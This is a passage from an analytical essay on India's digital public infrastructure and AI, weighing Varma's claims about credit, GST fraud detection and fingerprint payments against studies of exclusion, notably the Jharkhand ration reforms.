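Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, who chairs the drug company Biocon, also described at the summit what AI might do with such records. She imagined combining genetic data, scans and treatment results to estimate people's risk of disease and link that risk to insurance. This could catch illness early, but it could also let an insurer charge more to the people most likely to fall ill.

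India's tuberculosis (TB) programme already uses AI in a narrower way. According to Wadhwani, a phone app checks a person's cough for signs of the disease, and another model predicts which patients will stop taking their medicine, so that caseworkers can visit them first. Digital Watch's summary credits the cough test with a 25% rise in TB detection nationwide, but doesn't say how anyone separated its effect from other changes in the programme.

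These two tools depend on data systems to very different degrees. The cough test can run on a phone by itself, although someone must still record the result and arrange a proper laboratory test. Predicting who will abandon treatment requires patients' histories from the national TB database, which serves one disease programme. The example therefore shows the value of good public records, but gives little evidence about whether AI needs the general health records system that Varma expects to mature around 2030.

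### Credit for a shopkeeper

Credit is the example Varma explains best, and the one that relies most on digital public infrastructure. On *Trust Me, I Know What I'm Doing*, he describes a roadside shopkeeper, such as a banana seller, who runs out of cash by the 20th of the month. She borrows from a moneylender at 80%, 100% or even 200% interest because banks don't want her and she has no papers to show them. He says this is "like daily interest" rather than annual, but he is probably speaking loosely, since 100% a day would double her debt in a day. Even as yearly rates, these are very high.

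Suppose she borrows 10,000 rupees for ten days to restock her stall. At 100% a year, she would pay about 274 rupees in interest. At 24% a year, a plausible rate for a small unsecured loan from a bank, she would pay about 66. If she did this every month, the cheaper loan would save her around 2,500 rupees a year.

The bank has to cover all its costs from 66 rupees of interest. If a loan officer spends half a day visiting her stall and going through her accounts, at a cost of 500 rupees, the bank loses money even if she repays on time. It would have to charge about 183% a year to cover the visit alone. The moneylender can skip the visit because he already knows her, and he can charge far more than his costs because no bank is competing for her business.

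Now suppose the bank can check her for 10 rupees. She shares her bank history through an Account Aggregator, and software reads six months of UPI receipts. These records show what she earns on a normal day, whether she pays her suppliers and how low her balance falls before the end of the month. If the bank pays 8% a year for its funds, ten days of funding costs another 22 rupees, leaving 34 rupees for other costs and profit.

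But one borrower who never repays costs the bank 10,000 rupees, which wipes out what it earns on about 300 good loans. The check must therefore be not only cheap but also very good at predicting who will repay. AI could help by finding patterns in thousands of other borrowers' histories, although simpler statistical models can do much of this too. The bank could also offer a standing credit line, so that one check covers a year of small loans.

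Digitally signed tax invoices could do the same for larger businesses. A furniture maker waiting for a hotel to pay him could show a lender the invoice, and the lender could confirm that it is in the GST system and look at his earlier sales. The banana seller would gain little from this and would still rely on her UPI receipts, since traders her size generally don't have to register for GST.

A lender could do all this without digital public infrastructure by asking for printed bank statements, but people can forge those and someone has to read them. For a ten-day loan, checking them would cost more than the interest. The claim that AI needs this infrastructure is therefore strongest for very small loans and weakens as loans get larger, because the interest can then cover a manual check.

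The practical results are harder to judge. Sahamati's count of 500 million Account Aggregator consents shows that people share their data, but not how many got loans because of it. Banks may use the system only to speed up loans they would have made anyway. Better evidence would compare how many similar applicants with and without shared data got loans, what they paid and how many defaulted. Varma offers no such figures. In his February 2026 keynote, almost ten years after the RBI issued its rules for Account Aggregators, he listed access to capital among the things India had "not solved".

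Varma also recognises that easier credit can hurt people. He says a central banker asked to allow very fast lending would worry about a crisis like the American subprime collapse, with people taking on debts they cannot repay and some taking their own lives. A loan helps the shopkeeper if her customers will pay her next week. If her stall is losing money, the loan only postpones the problem, and quick approval makes it easy to repay each lender by borrowing from another. A careful lender might see this in her bank history, but only if she shares every account she uses. Varma proposes expanding in small yearly steps, which would give regulators time to notice rising defaults.

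### Catching tax fraud

Varma's example of AI already in use in India's digital systems is fraud detection in GST data. A business charges GST on what it sells, deducts the GST it paid on its supplies, and pays the government the difference. The fraud exploits this deduction. Suppose a shell company issues an invoice for a million rupees of steel that doesn't exist and adds 18% tax. The buyer deducts 180,000 rupees from its own tax bill, and the shell company disappears without paying the tax it charged.

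The "circular loops" that Varma mentions help such companies look genuine, because each seems to have real suppliers and customers. A single invoice would not reveal the loop. With all the invoices in one place, software can treat each company as a point and each sale as an arrow, then look for chains of arrows that lead back to their starting point. Honest companies sometimes trade in circles too, as when a steelworks buys machines made from its own steel. A machine-learning model can use other clues, such as goods that no lorry carried or a company that registered last month, to rank the rings by how suspicious they look, and an inspector can investigate the worst cases.

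This service could not exist without the rail, because no single company or local tax office sees the whole ring. It also needs no language model. Varma gave AIM no figures for how much money it recovers or how often it flags honest businesses. False alarms matter because a small company can run out of cash while waiting for officials to release a tax credit they blocked by mistake.

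## What Varma means by inclusion, and who is left out

Varma's rule is that a digital service must work for people with smartphones, people with basic phones and people with no phone. On *Trust Me, I Know What I'm Doing*, he estimated that roughly 500 million people have smartphones, 500 million have basic phones and 300 million have no phone. He said that if India had put its digital identity only in a phone wallet, it would have left out most of the country.

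Aadhaar also comes as a printed card with a digitally signed QR code. A clerk scans the code and software checks the signature, which lets a woman with no phone show that her card is genuine. The clerk must still compare her face with a photograph or take her fingerprint to confirm that the card is hers.

People can also get help from an operator at a terminal, much as a shopkeeper handles a card payment. Varma says his mother would rather walk to the bank and write a cheque than use an app. But a customer who relies on an operator cannot easily see what her fingerprint is authorising. Banerjee (2026), in *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look*, recalls that in 2017 agents selling Airtel SIM cards used customers' identity checks to open bank accounts the customers had not asked for. About 1.9 billion rupees of cooking-gas subsidies then went into more than three million of these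 accounts, or around 600 rupees each. Regulators later fined Airtel's bank.

### Fingerprint payments

For people with no phone, Varma gives the example of paying by fingerprint. He says they make 120 to 150 million UPI payments a month this way, "sending money to their spouses".

These transactions belong to the Aadhaar Enabled Payment System (AePS), not UPI. The Reserve Bank of India's *Aadhaar Enabled Payment System* (2025) describes AePS as a payment system in its own right. NPCI runs both but counts them separately. An AePS customer typically goes to a local agent, gives her Aadhaar number and the name of her bank, and presses a finger on a scanner. If the print matches, her bank takes the money from her account and the agent hands her cash.

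NPCI counted 315 million AePS transactions between different banks from October to December 2025, or about 105 million a month. That is a little below Varma's range, though transactions within a single bank could make up the difference. About 97% of the transactions NPCI counted were cash withdrawals. Transfers and payments to shops together came to less than 2%, or roughly 1.9 million a month. The pattern continued in 2026, with 84 to 100 million withdrawals a month from May to August, according to Dataful's *Year-, Month-, Volume and Value of Transactions performed through AePS* (2026).

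AePS is useful to a pensioner who lives far from a bank branch, but people mostly use it to withdraw cash, so it lacks the protection from theft that Varma's banana seller values in UPI. The figures also don't show how many AePS customers lack a phone.

Basic phones have made even less difference. In the same quarter, people made about 220,000 of the 62.8 billion UPI payments by dialling short codes on a basic phone. They can also pay through a voice call, but NPCI's table does not list those payments separately.

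Fingerprint payments often fail, too. In a project described in FinDev Gateway's *Grappling With India's National Biometric-Based Payments System* (2018), 56% of transactions failed. Mismatched fingerprints caused 35% of the failures, so about one attempt in five failed for that reason. Most of the women in the project did manual work that had worn down their fingerprints. In a later analysis from the Indian School of Business, about 23% of transactions were declined, including cases where the customer had too little money.

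*Fintech For The Poor* found that nearly a third of transactions failed, but that failures fell steeply as users gained experience and did not deter them from using the system. This supports Varma's view that people accept technology when it makes their lives easier. It is weaker evidence about people whose fingerprints the scanner never reads, since they get little chance to gain experience. Several banks had added face recognition as an alternative by July 2025, according to NPCI's *Abridged Minutes of 39th AePS Steering Committee Meeting* (2025).

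### Necessary but not sufficient

Varma admits that infrastructure is "only necessary", not sufficient. He compares it to a highway in a country where few people own cars or know how to drive. People may have a bank account and never use it, so he also wants awareness programmes that start from a practical need, such as a cheaper loan.

This concession is sensible, but it weakens the claim that the rails produce inclusion. If they work only alongside training, local agents and a reason to use them, those deserve part of the credit for any success. The claim also becomes hard to test, because defenders can credit the rails when a service reaches people and blame missing programmes when it doesn't. Even calling the rails "necessary" is too strong for services such as FarmerChat, which works without Aadhaar.

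India's chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, made a similar point in May 2026, saying that digital infrastructure "is not the same as digital inclusion in the fullest sense". He named elderly people, those with poor connections and those with low literacy among the groups still facing barriers, according to Rediff's *Digital Access, Data Governance Remain Challenges For India's DPI* (2026).

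### What he wants from AI

On *Trust Me, I Know What I'm Doing*, the host asked Varma what safeguards the age of AI needs. He replied that nothing can stop people pushing technology forward, so what matters is how they share the results. He wants wealth, knowledge and opportunity to spread well beyond the top of society. He also wants countries and communities to have "reasonable control" over their own future, and hundreds of companies to compete so that the world does not end up with one supplier.

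Varma stresses the danger of concentrated power, with a few people controlling resources and decisions while everyone else becomes second class. He was not discussing whether an AI system might act against its makers' wishes, so his optimism shouldn't be read as a view on that.

People may always be curious, but governments can delay or restrict particular uses of a technology, as Varma suggests for fast lending. His claim that nothing can stop technical advance is therefore also narrower than it sounds.

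Varma expects customers to restrain the AI companies. He argues that OpenAI and its rivals need revenue, and that if the whole world is their customer, "they can't screw their own customer". A company that mistreats its users can lose them to a competitor, but only if they have one to go to, so the argument depends on his third aim already being met.

It is also hard to reconcile with his own account of banking, in which people with $10 to deposit had no way to make the banks care. An AI company could likewise treat its paying business customers well and neglect a farmer who uses a free service in Bhojpuri. An AI system may also harm people who are not its customers. If a state government buys software to check welfare claims, the company has to please the government, not the widow whose claim the software rejects.

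Varma returned to the subject of concentrated power in a keynote in New Zealand in August 2026. He said infrastructure must let small businesses and individuals share in growth "rather than a chosen few", according to Digital Trust Hui's *Trust Infrastructure for Real-World Ecosystems* (2026). He said governments should support open standards and private companies should compete to build services on them, but he did not urge New Zealand to copy India's systems. According to the organisers' summary, he also said that UPI handles 33 billion transactions a month, about a third more than in November.

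### Food rations in Jharkhand

The best-studied evidence of exclusion comes from the Public Distribution System in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. Through this system, about 800 million Indians get subsidised food from local ration shops. An optional technology leaves people who don't use it no worse off, but Jharkhand made its new technology compulsory. From 2016, the state put electronic machines in the shops and required people to link their ration cards to Aadhaar and scan a fingerprint each time they collected food.

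The aim was to reduce theft by the dealers who run the shops. A dealer can give a customer less than her full ration, or record a sale to someone who received nothing. A fingerprint check may prevent false sales records, but it does little about short rations, because the customer is there to give her fingerprint.

In June 2017 Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and two colleagues surveyed 890 randomly chosen households in 32 villages across eight districts. They concluded that the reform had caused "pain without gain", because it had little effect on theft but made food harder to collect, especially for widows, old people and manual workers. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, by Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, summarises the survey and compares it with a much larger trial by Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar.

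The trial, whose sample represented 15.1 million people, randomised the order in which 132 sub-districts adopted the fingerprint checks, with 87 going first. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar report in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that the checks alone did not reduce theft. Exclusion rose by 2.4%, mainly among households that had not linked their cards, and people made more wasted trips to the shop. The two teams agree on this. Dealers were diverting about 20% of the grain in areas without the checks, but at most 3% of ration cards were fake, so the state had made everyone prove their identity to stop a fairly small amount of card fraud.

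In July 2017 the state also began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each dealer. If a customer was due 20 kilograms of rice and the records showed no sale to her, the state assumed the dealer still had it and sent 20 kilograms less the next month. The idea is reasonable, but the state applied it even to months before the policy began. In the areas that had adopted the machines first, the records showed the average dealer holding more than 7.7 tonnes of undistributed grain, about a month's supply. Many dealers had already disposed of some or all of it. The state sent less grain anyway, and in the first month a further 1.6 million people in those areas received nothing. After four months of complaints the state suspended the policy, then brought it back in August 2018.

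The two teams disagree about these four months. Muralidharan and colleagues say theft fell, and estimate that 51% of the cut in grain came from reduced theft and 49% from people's rations. Drèze and colleagues reply that the state was mostly recovering grain stolen earlier, and that the effect had largely faded within three months. Muralidharan and colleagues have good evidence that something changed. Supplies of sugar, salt and kerosene, which the policy did not cover, did not fall similarly. Even before the policy began, dealers in the areas with the machines expected the bribe for a shop licence to be 72% lower, presumably because they expected to steal less. Theft therefore probably fell for a time, but the four months cannot show whether the fall would have lasted.

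Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) estimate in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point. The state had also cancelled hundreds of thousands of ration cards that people had not linked to Aadhaar, calling them fake. About 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households, according to The Wire. Drèze and colleagues say that one of these cards belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died after prolonged hunger in September 2017.

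These studies describe one state almost a decade ago and can't show how often the checks fail today.

### How defenders reply

R. S. Sharma, a former head of UIDAI, says that exclusion comes from the uses of Aadhaar and not from Aadhaar itself. He argues in Founding Fuel's *Exclusion does not come from Aadhaar, but from its uses* that Aadhaar only confirms that a person is who she claims to be, and that whether to make it compulsory is a public policy question. He is right that Jharkhand's government chose to require it. But when a scanner wrongly rejects someone, the identity check has failed too. Varma also credits the rails with the bank accounts that people opened using Aadhaar, so harmful uses should count against the rails.

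A column in Mint says the predicted widespread exclusion never happened, and cites more than 130 billion Aadhaar checks. That total shows the system works most of the time, but it doesn't show how many checks failed, and people who have given up no longer add to it. At 2.31 billion checks a month, a 1% failure rate would mean about 23 million failures a month, though many people would succeed on a second try.

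Muralidharan and colleagues offer a better defence. They had earlier studied a biometric smartcard scheme in Andhra Pradesh, where theft fell and people found it easier to collect their money. Andhra Pradesh aimed to improve the service and let officials pay people by hand when the scanner failed. Jharkhand mainly wanted to save money, and in practice had no such fallback. The researchers blame this difference in priorities more than the technology, and found no sign that the biometric checks did more harm where internet connections were worse.

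This supports Varma's rule of always offering another channel, but it is weaker evidence for Aadhaar. Banerjee points out that the Andhra Pradesh cards ran on a separate state database and that the scheme began before Aadhaar existed. Drèze and colleagues also favour smartcards, which they consider simpler and more reliable.

### Disputed accuracy and savings

Subhashis Banerjee, a computer scientist at Ashoka University, also questions whether Aadhaar reliably gives each person only one number. UIDAI says it spots duplicates with 99.9% accuracy. India's state auditor reported in 2022 that UIDAI had produced this figure itself, and Banerjee says no outside body has been able to test the live database.

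Finding duplicates is much harder than checking one person's fingerprint against her own record. UIDAI has to compare each new applicant with everyone already enrolled, which for 1.4 billion people means about 10¹⁸ comparisons. To keep the chance of wrongly matching the last applicant to a stranger below one in 1,000, it would need a false match rate below about one in 1.4 trillion comparisons. UIDAI reduces the work by first sorting fingerprints into rough groups, but Banerjee says this doesn't make the matching more accurate. He also treats UIDAI's new AI matching system, introduced in 2026, as a sign that the problem remains unsolved, which is less convincing because organisations often upgrade systems that work.

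Banerjee's argument about money is stronger. The government says Aadhaar has saved hundreds of billions of rupees in welfare spending. Banerjee cites Khera's finding that one widely quoted figure came from confusing the total amount paid out with the amount of fraud prevented. The Jharkhand case shows another way savings can mislead, because cancelling a genuine family's ration card cuts spending just as cancelling a fake one does.

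### Missing legal safeguards

Rajkotwala and Jadhav argue that because no Indian statute defines digital public infrastructure, the organisations that run it have no clear set of duties. Aadhaar has its own law but UPI does not, and NPCI falls outside India's Right to Information Act. NPCI also sets the rules for payment apps while promoting one of its own, BHIM. A committee commissioned by the finance ministry recommended in 2016 that India separate running the infrastructure from regulating it, but India never did. BHIM carried only about 0.7% of UPI payments in late 2025, so the conflict of interest has not yet given NPCI control of the market.

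Their other example is Digi Yatra, which uses facial recognition to check passengers at airports. The government said travellers' data was stored on their phones and shared only with airports. Technical reporting in 2024 alleged that the app also sent data to cloud servers associated with a private contractor. No law required an independent check before launch. The DPDP Act requires yearly assessments and audits only of organisations the government designates.

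A legal definition would make it easier to impose such duties, but a law alone is not enough. People in Jharkhand lost their rations even after Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in 2016. A useful law would require every service to offer a fallback, warn people before cutting them off, and publish how often its checks fail.

### How AI could repeat these failures or ease them

AI could add new ways to lose a benefit. Suppose an old woman phones a voice service in Bhojpuri to ask why her pension has stopped, and the software misinterprets this as a request to cancel it. A farmer who gets an odd answer about mushrooms can ask again, but the pensioner may not discover the mistake until the next payment doesn't arrive. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call this kind of spreading error a "cross-layer cascade". Such errors can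 also happen without AI. The Quint describes a woman in Jharkhand who lost her pension because of a typing error on her Aadhaar card.

A model that predicts fraud could do more damage. If 3% of 100,000 ration cards are fake, a model that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine cards would flag 2,700 fake cards and 4,850 genuine ones. Nearly two-thirds of the flagged households would have done nothing wrong. Training the model on Jharkhand's cancelled cards would make it worse, because the state had labelled all of them fake. Unlinked cards tended to belong to poorer, less educated and lower-caste families, so the model could learn to treat poverty as a sign of fraud. Something similar happened in the Netherlands, where the authorities falsely flagged migrant families as fraud risks. Paola Galvez Callirgos, of the ethics organisation Globethics, cited that case at the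 February 2026 summit, according to Outlook India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

AI could also catch such mistakes. Software could flag two spellings that probably refer to the same woman, so that an official can check before her pension stops. It could also find ration shops where unusually many fingerprints fail. Muralidharan and colleagues want governments to phone beneficiaries regularly and ask whether they received their food, and a voice model could make those calls cheaply in many languages. The calls would miss people with no phone, so someone would have to visit them.

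The summit panel that followed Varma's keynote discussed such safeguards. Robert Opp, of the United Nations Development Programme, said that governments which measure only efficiency will "probably rush ahead and leave people out", according to Digital Watch's transcript. He wanted inclusion to be the main measure of success from the design stage. His contrast is close to the difference between Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand. Hans Wijayasuriya, speaking for Sri Lanka's government, called for tests for bias, decisions people can understand, careful handling of consent and a "human in the loop".

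Explanations would have helped in Jharkhand, where nobody told families why they had lost their cards. Human involvement is harder to get right, because ration dealers were already part of the process. Drèze and colleagues describe a widow, Olasi, whose fingerprints did not work but whose dealer gave her rice anyway. Once the state started deducting unrecorded rice from his next delivery, giving her rice would cost him money. A human check protects people like Olasi only if the person checking can overrule the machine without being punished, and Wijayasuriya did not say who would have that power.
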